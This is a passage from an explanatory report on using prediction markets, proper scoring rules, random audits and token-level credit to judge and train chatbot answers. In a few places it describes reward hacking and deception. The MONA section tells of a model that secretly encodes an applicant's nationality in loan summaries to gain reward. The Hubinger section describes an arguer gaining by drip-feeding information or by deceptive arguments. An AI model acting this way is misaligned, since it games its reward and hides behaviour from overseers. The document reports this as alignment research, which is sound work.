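| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple mean of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs only | 0.249 |
| Recent beliefs, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, pushed toward 0 or 1 | 0.210 |
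| Market price | 0.227 |

Market prices beat the simple mean of stated beliefs by 0.056. Dropping old statements improved the combined estimate by 0.034, and weighting people by their records improved it by another 0.032, which put the stated beliefs slightly ahead. The best forecaster's opinion could count 10,000 times as much as the worst's. The last step, called extremizing, changes a combined probability p to p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which turns 70% into 84%. This is reasonable when each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious.

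The final difference between beliefs and prices could easily be chance. But it suggests that most of the market's advantage over a simple average comes from discounting stale opinions and giving successful people more influence. Averaging the prices with the weighted beliefs was significantly better than using prices alone, but no better on average than using the weighted beliefs alone.

However, the participants could see the current bids and the last price when they stated their beliefs, so their statements may have been good partly because a market was running. The experiment by Atanasov and colleagues doesn't have this problem because its poll participants were in a separate group, although they had scores, rankings and in some cases teammates to motivate them.

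Markets give more weight to successful traders, who accumulate funds and can place larger bets, while unsuccessful traders run out of money. The effect resembles Dawid and Skene's weighting of raters, except that resolved bets supply the correct answers. In Dana and colleagues' market, the ten most active people accounted for 44% of the shares ordered. Gomez-Cram's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* describes an analysis of 1.7 million accounts on Polymarket, a blockchain-based exchange. About 3% of the accounts made persistent profits and were responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the truth. Those profits came from the losses of the majority.

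### Accuracy on the large exchanges

Public markets had a good record before the recent boom. Hanson reports that the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, came closer to US presidential results than major polls did in 451 of 591 comparisons. Studies in 2025 and 2026 have had far more data, mainly from Polymarket and its federally regulated US rival, Kalshi.

Crane and Strumpf, partly using data that Kalshi supplied, compared forecasts during the last month of the 2024 US presidential race. On the ordinary Brier scale, where lower is better, Polymarket scored 0.166 and Kalshi 0.185, while three leading poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. The traders were not representative of voters, since 86% of Kalshi's were male and half were under 30. But traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the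 politics of their home areas. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on the losing candidate.

The thirty days of national scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because they all concern one event. A constant forecast of 60% for the eventual winner would have scored 0.16, and a constant 50% would have scored 0.25. A single election can't show whether the 60% forecast reflected better information or luck. Across 56 state and district contests, Kalshi scored 0.041 and the two poll-based models scored 0.046 and 0.053, but the outcomes of those contests tend to be correlated.

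Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the same campaign. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* reports their finding that 93% of markets on PredictIt, an exchange with low betting limits, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Prices for identical contracts also differed between exchanges. But PredictIt was the least accurate in Crane and Strumpf's national comparison, with a score of 0.219, so the ranking of exchanges depends heavily on which contracts and measures researchers choose.

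Economic forecasts allow prediction markets to be tested repeatedly. Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi with the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of professional forecasters. On the day of each US consumer price release, Kalshi's median forecast missed by 0.063 percentage points on average and the consensus by 0.081. For unemployment, the errors were 0.107 and 0.109. Kalshi also correctly predicted every Federal Reserve rate decision the day before the meeting, but its advantage over interest-rate futures came from a single meeting in September 2024.

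Gómez-Cram reports that Polymarket prices correctly predicted whether firms would beat analysts' earnings forecasts 78% of the time one day ahead, compared with 62% for the analysts. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that analysts update their forecasts infrequently, so part of this gap may come from more recent information in the market prices.

Market prices can be informative without being accurate probabilities. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) used 353 million trades to test calibration, meaning whether events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Political prices were too close to 50%, while short-term weather prices were too extreme. Le estimated that a political contract trading at 70 cents a week before resolution had about an 83% chance of paying out. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found a related bias on Kalshi,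 where cheap contracts on unlikely events won far less often than buyers needed to break even. A developer using prices as a training reward would have to correct them for each kind of question, using a history of resolved markets.

### When few people trade

Kalshi's advantage disappeared in 24 House of Representatives races, where trading totaled only $236,000. It scored 0.241, while the poll-based model FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 (lower is better). Crane and Strumpf attribute this to weaker financial incentives, but acknowledge that six days of trading are too few to rule out the possibility that Kalshi just had a bad week.

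Thin trading also leaves prices out of date. Diercks and colleagues found this in contracts on extreme economic outcomes, which few people trade. In Dana and colleagues' experiment, prices did worse relative to stated beliefs when the bid-ask spread, the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, was wide. When the spread was negligible and the question was about to resolve, prices had a small advantage over stated beliefs. Dana and colleagues estimated that either a spread of about 21 percentage points or three months left before resolution would cancel that advantage.

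More money doesn't reliably make prediction markets more accurate. Asterisk (2026) analyzed Kalshi and Polymarket contracts and found that higher volume went with greater accuracy only in markets lasting at least 90 days. The article suggests that popular short-term markets may attract less informed traders. It also describes Kalshi's early Covid markets, which averaged about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of these markets gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain threshold, which they did.

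Small markets can still work when the traders know the subject. Dreber and colleagues (2015) and Camerer and colleagues (2016, 2018) studied markets on whether scientific findings would replicate. Dana and colleagues cite the 2018 study as an example of a small market of academics that predicted successfully. Hanson reports that markets at Hewlett-Packard beat official sales forecasts six times out of eight. Dana and colleagues also cite Cowgill and Zitzewitz's 2015 study of Google, Ford and a third firm as evidence that internal markets can succeed without financial incentives. But they note that repeated polls have beaten markets when the information was complex and there were few participants.

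A market on one chatbot answer would probably be thinner than any of these. Hanson's market maker always offers a price to trade at, but *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) explains that with a single trader it becomes an ordinary scoring rule. The price is then that trader's estimate, whether the trader is one of the two raters who know about warfarin or one of the eight who don't. For judging thousands of answers, scored forecasts from raters with known records look more practical than an open market on each answer. Raters could build those records over about twenty audited answers, if their skill on those answers carries over to the errors that matter.

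## Markets that forecast a later human verdict on a model's answer

A developer can run a market on a chatbot's medical advice by letting people bet on what a pharmacist would conclude about each answer, then having the pharmacist audit a few of them. The betting produces a price quickly, and the audits can follow days later.

*Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (Christiano, 2016) proposed a similar division of labor for online comments. A trusted moderator judges a limited number of comments, and a machine-learning model learns to predict the moderator's decisions on the rest. Readers also judge comments, but the model uses their judgments only as evidence of what the moderator would decide. If the pharmacist usually sides with the two raters who know about warfarin, a model trained this way can learn to follow them rather than the other eight.

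Bets can replace or correct the trained model. For each answer, an automated market maker like Hanson's offers bets on whether an auditor would call the answer faulty. The developer uses the closing price to set the training reward, or withholds the answer if the price is too high. An auditor then checks perhaps one answer in a hundred, chosen at random. The verdict settles the bets on that answer, and the developer refunds the bets on the rest.

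### Why a lottery has to choose the audits

Auditing only the answers with the highest prices gives bettors a reason to lie, even though it looks like a better use of the pharmacist's time. Suppose the developer audits an answer only if its price closes at 0.5 or higher, and b, which sets the size of the payments, is $100. One answer stands at 0.6, and the last rater to trade thinks the probability of a fault is 0.1. Moving the price to 0.1 prevents the audit and earns nothing, while stopping at 0.5 earns $18.3 on average. Another answer stands at 0.2, and its last rater thinks the probability is 0.4. Moving the price to 0.4 earns nothing, but moving it to 0.5 triggers an audit and earns $8.5 on average. Both answers close at 0.5, although their last raters think the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4.

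*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) analyzes the general form of this problem. In its example, a manager will hire whichever of two developers is forecast as more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B. An expert thinks A's chance is 70% and agrees about B. An honest report would earn the expert nothing, because the manager would hire B and nobody would find out how A would have done. But if the expert corrects A's forecast to 70% and pushes B's below that, the manager will hire A and the expert can collect the reward for the correction.

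Forecasts about an answer that nobody audits cannot be scored, just like forecasts about a developer whom nobody hires. Chen and colleagues proved that a market can make an honest trade strictly better than any other single trade only if the decision maker has a nonzero chance of choosing each option, whatever the forecasts. The market can then divide the payment for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it, which removes the advantage of steering the choice. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could audit 5% of high-priced answers and 0.5% of the others if it multiplied the payments by 20 and 200 respectively. Auditing every answer at the same rate is simpler and needs no such correction.

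### Paying people to read

Rare audits save money, but they also weaken the incentive to read carefully. Suppose the price is 0.5 and a rater who reads the answer can correctly raise it to 0.9. If the developer audits 1% of answers, the rater's expected gain is

0.01 × b × [0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5)] = 0.0037b.

If reading the answer costs the rater 50 cents' worth of time, b must be about $136 to cover it. The rater then wins $80 if an audit finds a fault, loses $219 if it finds none, and gets nothing on the 99% of answers that nobody audits. Over 1,000 such answers, the rater can expect to win $500, just enough to pay for the reading, but the total would typically vary by about $320 in either direction. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns of this effect in decision markets, where small probabilities make rewards highly variable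 and expose the sponsor to large worst-case losses.

The developer's average cost is more manageable. For each answer, the developer pays the 50 cents that the rater expects to win, plus a hundredth of the cost of an audit. If an audit costs $30, the total is 80 cents per answer, compared with $30 if every answer were audited.

Rare faults make the stakes much larger. If one answer in a hundred is faulty and the price starts at 0.01, b must be about $893 for even a reader who identifies faults with certainty to recover an average of 50 cents per answer. The developer would then pay that reader about $4,100 for a single audited fault.

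In the first example, b needs to be only 27 cents if a language model can read an answer for a tenth of a cent. That is a good reason to let models do most of the betting and have people bet only against prices they think are wrong. But people would still have to find those prices, and if the models are usually right, wrong prices will be as hard to find as rare faults.

### When the forecast changes the verdict

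An auditor who sees the market price may be swayed by it. Proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only when a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examined forecasts that can influence the outcomes they predict. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after taking the forecast's own influence into account. There can be several fixed points. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published, so the newspaper can't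 choose between them on accuracy alone.

Even with only one fixed point, a scoring rule may reward a different forecast. Suppose that an auditor who sees a forecast of p calls the answer faulty with probability 0.36 + 0.4p. The fixed point is 0.6, but a lone forecaster who wants the lowest expected Brier score should report 0.8. The auditor will then find a fault 68% of the time, and the expected Brier score will be 0.232, compared with 0.240 for reporting 0.6. The forecast of 0.8 is off by 12 percentage points, but it scores better because it makes the verdict more predictable.

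Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this weakness in some situations, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. Errors of more than 5 to 10% were common in their simple simulations. They showed that for yes-or-no questions, some rules can bring the best forecast as close as desired to a fixed point if the forecast's influence is limited, but that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation in a model that includes audits, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids the problem.

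Competition among traders also helps. Oesterheld and colleagues found that prediction markets settle at or near fixed points. If the price were 0.8 and the auditor found faults 68% of the time, a trader whose bets were too small to affect the verdict much could profit by betting that the auditor would find no faults.

For audits of a fixed text, the simplest remedy is to hide the price from the auditor. Hiding it doesn't work if the bets depend on what happens to patients, because the forecast may change their treatment. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Extra care would cut one group's risk from 90% to 20%. The forecaster scores best by predicting exactly 70%, the closest they can get to 90% without triggering the care that would save most of these patients.

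Asking for separate forecasts with and without extra care doesn't solve the problem. The forecaster can say that the risk is 90% without extra care and even higher with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and nobody discovers that the second forecast was false.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and subtract the average of the others' scores from each one's own. Steering the hospital toward a predictable outcome then raises everyone's score equally, so nobody gains an advantage. Hudson proved that the hospital will choose the best action in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, training models this way made their forecasts more accurate and led to better decisions.

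The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, but raters with different private signals don't. The forecasters' expected scores are also zero in equilibrium, so the developer would have to pay for their reading time separately.

### Forecasting a verdict after the arguments

If the auditor doesn't know about warfarin, even a perfect forecast of the verdict will favor the ibuprofen answer. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger (2020) proposed training a model to forecast what a person would believe after hearing all the relevant arguments.

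The simplest version uses two models and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the knee answer is dangerous. The first model, the predictor, estimates the probability that the person will say yes. The second, the arguer, is given this estimate and writes an argument to shift it as far as possible. The predictor then makes a new estimate that takes the argument into account, and the two models repeat these steps until the estimates stop changing. The person then reads the arguments and gives a verdict. Training rewards the predictor for how well each estimate forecast that verdict, and the arguer for how far each argument moved the next estimate.

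Suppose the predictor starts at 10% and the arguer points out the danger of combining ibuprofen with warfarin. The estimate rises to 90%, and the person agrees. After enough training on such cases, the predictor should start near 90% because its first estimate already accounts for the argument. The developer can then use the predictor alone, which makes the method fast enough for a live check.

Hubinger compares the predictor to a market maker and the arguer to a trader who can change the probability of the event being traded. A stable prediction suggests that no available argument would move it much. The comparison requires the arguer to be myopic, meaning it considers only the reward for its current step. An arguer that planned ahead could earn more reward by releasing information in small pieces.

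However, a stable belief can still be false. The person may find a false argument more convincing than any true one, and the predictor would then learn to forecast the mistaken belief. Hubinger accepts that this could happen and proposes cross-examination as a remedy. The arguer can question or inspect a saved copy of itself from when it made an earlier argument, and exposing a contradiction or evidence of deception shifts the estimate and earns a reward. Later arguments can then undo earlier ones, but only if the lie leaves detectable traces and the person believes the exposure. In the discussion below the post, Hubinger conceded that some bad arguments might remain more convincing even after the person had heard every counterargument.

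Commenters also questioned whether the estimates would settle. One described a person who has to estimate how many coins in a large set landed heads but can look at only one at a time. The person counts each unseen coin as half a head, so every coin the arguer reveals changes the estimate by half a head. The arguer can keep earning rewards by revealing coins one by one, but would earn nothing if the predictor gave the true total immediately. Hubinger replied that an arguer that took account of its effect on the predictor's training would not be myopic in the required sense, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether training could guarantee that kind of myopia.

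Another commenter asked how the method would handle a question like whether liberal democracy is a good idea, put to an educated person in 1690. Centuries of argument haven't settled it, so a forecast of that person's view after a fixed number of rounds might mostly reflect their background beliefs. Hubinger would continue each training question until the estimates converged, but couldn't say how the predictor would handle a question that took longer than any in its training.

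### Tests without a human verdict

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested a simplified version on 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. Two copies of the same model played predictor and arguer on questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The predictor made at most ten judgments, stopping early if the last three were within 0.2 of each other. The researchers then compared the accuracy of its first and final judgments.

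| Model family | Factual questions (TruthfulQA) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | Justice (ETHICS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.7 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Qwen | +6.1 | +6.7 | +10.0 |
| Llama | +5.0 | +0.9 | −0.9 |

These are average changes in percentage points, and individual models varied widely. Qwen 8B improved by 11 to 18 points on all five sets of questions, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B got slightly worse on four of them. Medium-sized models tended to gain the most. Gho and colleagues suggest that the smallest models couldn't make good use of the arguments and that the largest had less room to improve or were too confident in their first answers.

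The gains show that exchanging arguments can help a model correct itself, but some of the improvement may come from having more chances to reconsider. Gho and colleagues also report up to 8% higher accuracy than with debate, in which models argue for opposing answers, although debate produced larger gains over its own starting point in some configurations.

The experiment tests only part of Hubinger's proposal, because the predictor wasn't trained to forecast a person's verdict and no person gave one. The questions had known answers, and Gho and colleagues assumed that both copies would act in good faith. The stopping rule was also so loose that estimates of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.60 would count as settled, even though they move from no to yes.

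### Paying for the missing context

Information is hard to sell because buyers can't judge it without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Weiss and colleagues' information bazaar avoids this problem by having a language model inspect the offers and choose which ones are worth buying. The model's owner receives only those.

Inspection doesn't reveal what a seller has left out. In the example from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh described earlier, a claim raises a forecaster's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, and further context brings it down to 0.2. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who has seen only the claim values it at

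0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.311.

The same calculation gives the claim and context together a value of only 0.044, so a seller paid for the immediate effect earns seven times as much by hiding the context. But someone who knows both facts can see that the claim alone does harm, because with a true probability of 0.2, moving the estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the expected score by 0.047.

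Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend the bazaar by letting sellers offer more information about whether to buy. When the buyer's model considers a claim, another seller can offer context for it, and a further model can investigate that offer in the same way, down to a fixed depth.

The buyer has to remember what it learns while evaluating offers. Suppose it is choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. It learns from the first offers that legumes are toxic and rice is unhealthy, and from a second-level offer that boiling removes the toxins. If it used the second-level fact only to evaluate the first offers and then forgot it, it would choose rice instead of boiled legumes.

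They proved that an ideal Bayesian buyer, before seeing any offers, would expect to do at least as well with this recursive protocol as with any other protocol in which it must pay for the information it keeps. The theorem doesn't guarantee the best decision given everything the sellers know, because some of that information may cost too much to buy.

For training language models, they propose a different mechanism that extends Hubinger's idea beyond yes-or-no questions. Copies of a model take turns adding information until none can profit by adding more. The human evaluator then uses all the information to reward each copy for how much its addition improved the decision, minus the addition's cost. In the forecasting example, if costs are negligible, a copy that gave only the claim would earn −0.047 once a second copy added the context, and the second copy would earn 0.092. A first copy that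 gave both facts would earn 0.044 and leave nothing for the second to correct.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that in equilibrium the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably add to, and the later copies stay silent. If several statements meet that condition, the first copy chooses the one with the highest immediate value to the evaluator. They have built a working server for the recursive market, but the theorem about training is about ideal reasoners and is not an experiment with human raters.

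Even ideal reasoners may never reveal the best information. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's counterexample, a correct statement would improve the evaluator's decision by 1, but a misleading reply can counter it at little cost, and refuting that reply costs 100. The first copy therefore withholds the correct statement. A warning about ibuprofen could be withheld for the same reason if a critic could reply in one line that low doses are harmless, and rebutting that line required a long review of bleeding studies. The two researchers hope to prove that the resulting loss can't exceed some measure of the cost of defending the correct information, but they haven't yet done so.

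## Betting on an answer token by token

A market on a finished answer can show that the answer is probably faulty, but not where the fault lies. Token-level betting would keep the market open while the model writes. Participants would trade on how an auditor would judge the finished answer, and the price could move with each token (a word or word fragment).

There appears to be no published trial of token-by-token betting with human bettors. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) describes a related experiment. People read the start of a passage, saw two candidates for the next token, and earned points by stating how likely each was to be the original one. They didn't have to judge whether the text was any good.

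### Credit as a change in price

Let the price be the probability that the auditor will call the finished answer sound. If p₀ is the price before the model starts writing and pₜ is the price after token t, the credit for that token is

cₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁.

The credits add up to the final price minus the first, because every price in between cancels out.

Suppose the model tells the patient with the sore knee, "Try taking ibuprofen daily", and each word is one token. The price starts at 0.70.

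| Token | Price after the token | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Try | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| taking | 0.71 | −0.01 |
| ibuprofen | 0.35 | −0.36 |
| daily | 0.30 | −0.05 |

The credits add up to −0.40, and "ibuprofen" accounts for nine-tenths of the fall, so the traders suspect an error there. Ordinary training locates errors less precisely. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, gives every token of a solution the same credit, so a mistake in the last step counts equally against all the good steps before it.

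Token-level betting also gives the model no reason to pad its answers, because a sentence that leaves the price unchanged earns no reward. By contrast, *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) based 40% of a model's reward on the share of its steps that a second model marked correct, and the model learned to split simple operations into many trivial steps.

### Prices as estimates of value

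In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the average reward a model would receive if it continued from a given point. An accurate price likewise gives the auditor's expected verdict. Process rewards, which score the steps of an answer separately, often rely on a similar quantity. For example, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the text so far.

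An accurate price already averages over everything the model might write next. Suppose the model had a 10% chance of writing "ibuprofen", which would move the price to 0.35, and a 90% chance of naming a safer remedy, which would move it to 0.75. The price beforehand should be 0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.71. The credit of −0.36 therefore measures how much worse "ibuprofen" is than the model's average choice at that point, a difference researchers call the advantage. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that advantages make better process rewards than values do, because they measure the progress made at each step.

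*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes an earlier market that produced value estimates, the Hayek machine, in which small programs bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, collects any reward from its action, and receives the next winner's bid. In equilibrium the bids equal the value function, so a program's profit is its reward plus the change in value. Unlike these programs, which choose the actions, token-level bettors would only forecast the result.

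### When wrong prices do no lasting harm

Traders will sometimes misprice a half-written answer. Potential-based reward shaping, a technique that Ng and colleagues analyzed in 1999, shows when such mistakes leave the model's best policy, meaning its best way of choosing tokens, unchanged. At each step the model receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s and s′ are the situations before and after the step, Φ (the potential) estimates how promising a situation is, and γ is the discount on later rewards. If γ is 1 and Φ is the price, F is the token's credit. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the best policies stay the same even if the potential is wrong, provided that it is zero at the end of the task. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) allows the potential to depend on the whole history, as a price does, but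 requires the same discount for the extra reward as for the main one.

To meet these conditions, the developer has to subtract the closing price and add the verdict, v, which is 1 for a sound answer and 0 for a faulty one. After "daily", the model would receive another v − 0.30, making the total v − 0.70. The opening price of 0.70 was fixed before the model wrote anything, so only the verdict can change the total. A wrong price halfway through might slow the training, but it couldn't give a faulty answer a higher total than a sound one.

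An unaudited answer has no verdict to add, so its total is the closing price minus the opening price, and the model learns to write answers with high closing prices. Random audits could correct this on average. If the developer audits 1% of answers, it can multiply the final correction, here v − 0.30, by 100 on those answers. But a "faulty" verdict would then produce a correction of −30, while no single price change can exceed 1, so a handful of audits would dominate the training.

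*Tev* (2026) deliberately gives up the guarantee to reward partial progress on long tasks. It still ensures that any attempt that passes the final check scores higher than any that fails. Closing prices do not ensure this, because a dangerous answer that fools the traders can close above a sound one.

The sources differ on whether the guarantee holds when the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* says it does, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that it no longer applies directly if the potential is updated along with the model. The intermediate prices of any one answer will still cancel if the developer uses the prices recorded at the time. But constantly retraining the traders would make the credits a less steady training signal.

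### When the next sentence fixes the problem

Some tokens look wrong until the model finishes the sentence. Suppose the answer says ibuprofen is a common choice for knee pain, then warns the patient not to take it with warfarin. The price might fall from 0.71 to 0.35 at "ibuprofen" and rise to 0.90 after the warning. If training weights each token by its own credit alone, "ibuprofen" gets −0.36, and the model may learn not to mention the drug even in a warning.

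Giving each token the sum of the credits from that token to the end of the answer avoids this. The name would then get 0.90 − 0.71, or +0.19. But it also makes real errors harder to locate. In "Try taking ibuprofen daily", the four tokens would get −0.40, −0.42, −0.41 and −0.05, so the harmless "Try" would count against the model almost as much as "ibuprofen". The guarantee from reward shaping applies to these sums, but not to a model that learns from each price change alone.

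Traders who know the model's habits would reduce the problem. If the model nearly always follows the drug's name with a warning, the price should barely move when the name appears. A fall to 0.35 would mean that the traders thought a warning unlikely, and the low credit would then be right on average, though too low for the occasional answer that did add one.

The developer could also record prices only at the ends of sentences, when the model has had a chance to complete the thought, and might lose little detail by doing so. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) measured credit as the change in average accuracy between reasoning steps and found no change at most of them, because a correct conclusion often takes several steps to reach. Its method therefore credits earlier steps with a discounted share of the next significant change.

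### Too fast and too expensive for people

People can't read quickly enough to bet on every token of a live answer. For example, a model that writes 50 tokens a second would finish a 300-word answer, or about 400 tokens, in eight seconds, while someone who reads four words a second would need 75 seconds. Even if the model slowed to that pace, the reader would have less than a fifth of a second per token to notice a problem and place a bet.

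During training, people could instead bet on a replay, one sentence at a time, but this would still take a lot of work. Rahman and colleagues point out that the most widely used set of human judgments on reasoning steps needed 800,000 labels to cover 12,000 problems, or about 67 per problem.

The subsidy adds to the cost. One market can stay open for the whole answer, so the amount the developer risks doesn't grow with the number of tokens. With Hanson's market maker, an opening price of 0.5 and b set to $1, the developer risks 69 cents per answer, or about $693 million a day for a service that handles a billion requests a day.

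Reducing b to one cent would lower the figure to $6.9 million, but would also make traders' expected gains a hundred times smaller. Even with b at $1, a trader who correctly moves the price from 0.71 to 0.35 expects to gain 27.7 cents, and one who correctly moves it from 0.70 to 0.72 expects a tenth of a cent. Random audits don't lower the cost, because b has to rise as audits become rarer.

Trained models would therefore have to place most of the bets, and people would audit a random sample of answers to settle those bets. The models could be much smaller than the one writing the answer. People could concentrate on sentences where the price dropped sharply or the models' bets conflicted.

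Letting models settle the bets as well would be risky. Rahman and colleagues tried rewarding a model for agreeing with the consensus of its own 16 solutions. Training went well at first but collapsed after 150 steps, when the model had learned to give identical wrong answers. An auditor outside the market can catch wrong answers that the solutions agree on.

But traders forecast what the auditor will say, including the auditor's mistakes. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) consider using a prediction market to approve each step of a model's work. In one of their test tasks, a model summarizing loan applications can gain reward by secretly encoding an applicant's nationality in its summary. Traders might notice the trick and correctly forecast a high reward without telling anyone that the behavior was unintended.

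In live use, the developer could stop the model when the price fell below 0.4, before it wrote "daily". To keep the audits random, the developer would have to let the model finish a sample of the stopped answers without showing them to the user.

Even when models supply the estimates, crediting each part of an answer separately may not be worth the extra computation. Singh and colleagues cut a model's solutions to math problems into six segments, had the model finish each partial solution four times, and credited each segment with the change in the model's success rate. After the same number of training updates, this method was 1.5 percentage points ahead of ordinary GRPO, but the extra attempts made up 91% of the generated text. It was 14.3 points behind when both methods generated the same number of tokens, and 7.8 points behind when both trained for the same time.

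That experiment used small models and problems that a program could grade for almost nothing. Token-level credit would be more likely to pay for itself where each verdict requires a $30 audit, because the developer would want to learn as much as possible from each verdict.

### Models that bet on other models

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) tested whether models can usefully bet on other models' answers. Three models predicted whether six others would answer each of 100 math and logic questions correctly. They saw the questions and short descriptions of the six models, but not the answers. In half the runs, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of a fictional currency on each prediction, at even odds.

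Betting raised accuracy from 79.1% to 81.5%, a difference that could be chance. The size of the stakes was more informative:

| Stake | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The payment rule doesn't explain this pattern. At even odds, a bettor who wanted the highest average winnings would stake the maximum on its surest predictions until its money ran out. The models used a range of stakes instead, which suggests they had some sense of their own confidence.

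Much of that confidence may have been about which model was answering. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, while the other two managed 22% and 38%. Always betting on the first four and against the other two would have been right 86% of the time. The bettors saw results after each of four rounds, so they could have learned this rule. In the runs with stakes, their accuracy rose from 75.3% to 87.2%, close to what the rule would have achieved. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether models can find the word where an answer goes wrong.

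Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, use wagers to decide how much each model's forecast should count. In their mechanism, WALLA, each model reports a probability and a wager w. Once the answer is known, it receives

w × (S − S_others − cw),

where S is its score under a proper scoring rule, S_others is a score based only on the other models' reports, and c is a constant. A model's forecast affects only S, so honesty is its best strategy whatever it wagers. If it expects to beat the others by A, its average payment is wA − cw², which is highest at w = A/(2c). A model that expects to do worse than the others should wager nothing.

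The combined forecast is an average weighted by the wagers. Suppose c is 0.5, one model predicts an advantage of 0.3 and a 90% chance of a fault, and another predicts an advantage of 0.1 and a 50% chance. They wager 0.3 and 0.1, and the combined probability is 80%. Adding eight models that predict no advantage wouldn't change it, because they would wager nothing.

Luo and colleagues trained a small network for each model that sets the model's wagers based on its internal state and past payments. In one test, four copies of a medical model answered biomedical questions, and one copy, chosen at random each time, received a relevant research abstract. Weighting the copies by their wagers gave the right answer 87.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for a plain average. With eight copies, the figures were 87.1% and 67.2%. The copy with the abstract would have been right 87.6% of the time alone,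 so the wagers nearly always identified it.

The benefit was smaller when four different models received no extra information. On medical exam questions, WALLA scored 81.2%, compared with 76.5% for the plain average and 79.8% for the best single model. On a general knowledge test, it scored 86.8%, slightly below the best single model's 87.2%.

These results are encouraging for cases like the ibuprofen answer, where most of the pool lacks the relevant fact. But the wagers depend on models correctly estimating when they have an advantage, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that overconfident models may wager too much. Each model reports only once per question, so a token-level version would need new forecasts and wagers as the answer developed, and enough audits to train the networks that choose them.

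### Auctions that sell influence over the text

Token auctions sound similar but serve a different purpose. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) describes an auction in which advertisers bid for influence over each token of a text. Each advertiser supplies a language model that gives probabilities for the next token, and the auction combines these probabilities according to the bids. In the paper's example, a fictitious airline and a fictitious resort share an advertisement for a holiday in Hawaii, and raising one company's bid shifts the text in its favor.

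Under the simplest version of the rule, the combined probability is an average weighted by the bids. If a painkiller manufacturer's model gave "ibuprofen" a probability of 0.8, a rival's gave it 0.2, and the manufacturer bid three times as much, the word would appear with probability 0.65. No auditor settles these bids, so the manufacturer gets the higher probability it paid for even if the patient takes warfarin, which can cause serious bleeding when combined with ibuprofen.

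## Peer prediction: paying raters without knowing the right answer

Peer prediction pays a rater according to how well their report predicts other raters' reports, so it needs no answer key. A developer can pay raters as soon as two people have rated the same answer. Bets on a chatbot's answer, by contrast, can't be settled without an expensive audit, and no audit can settle a matter of opinion such as tone.

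### Why paying for agreement fails

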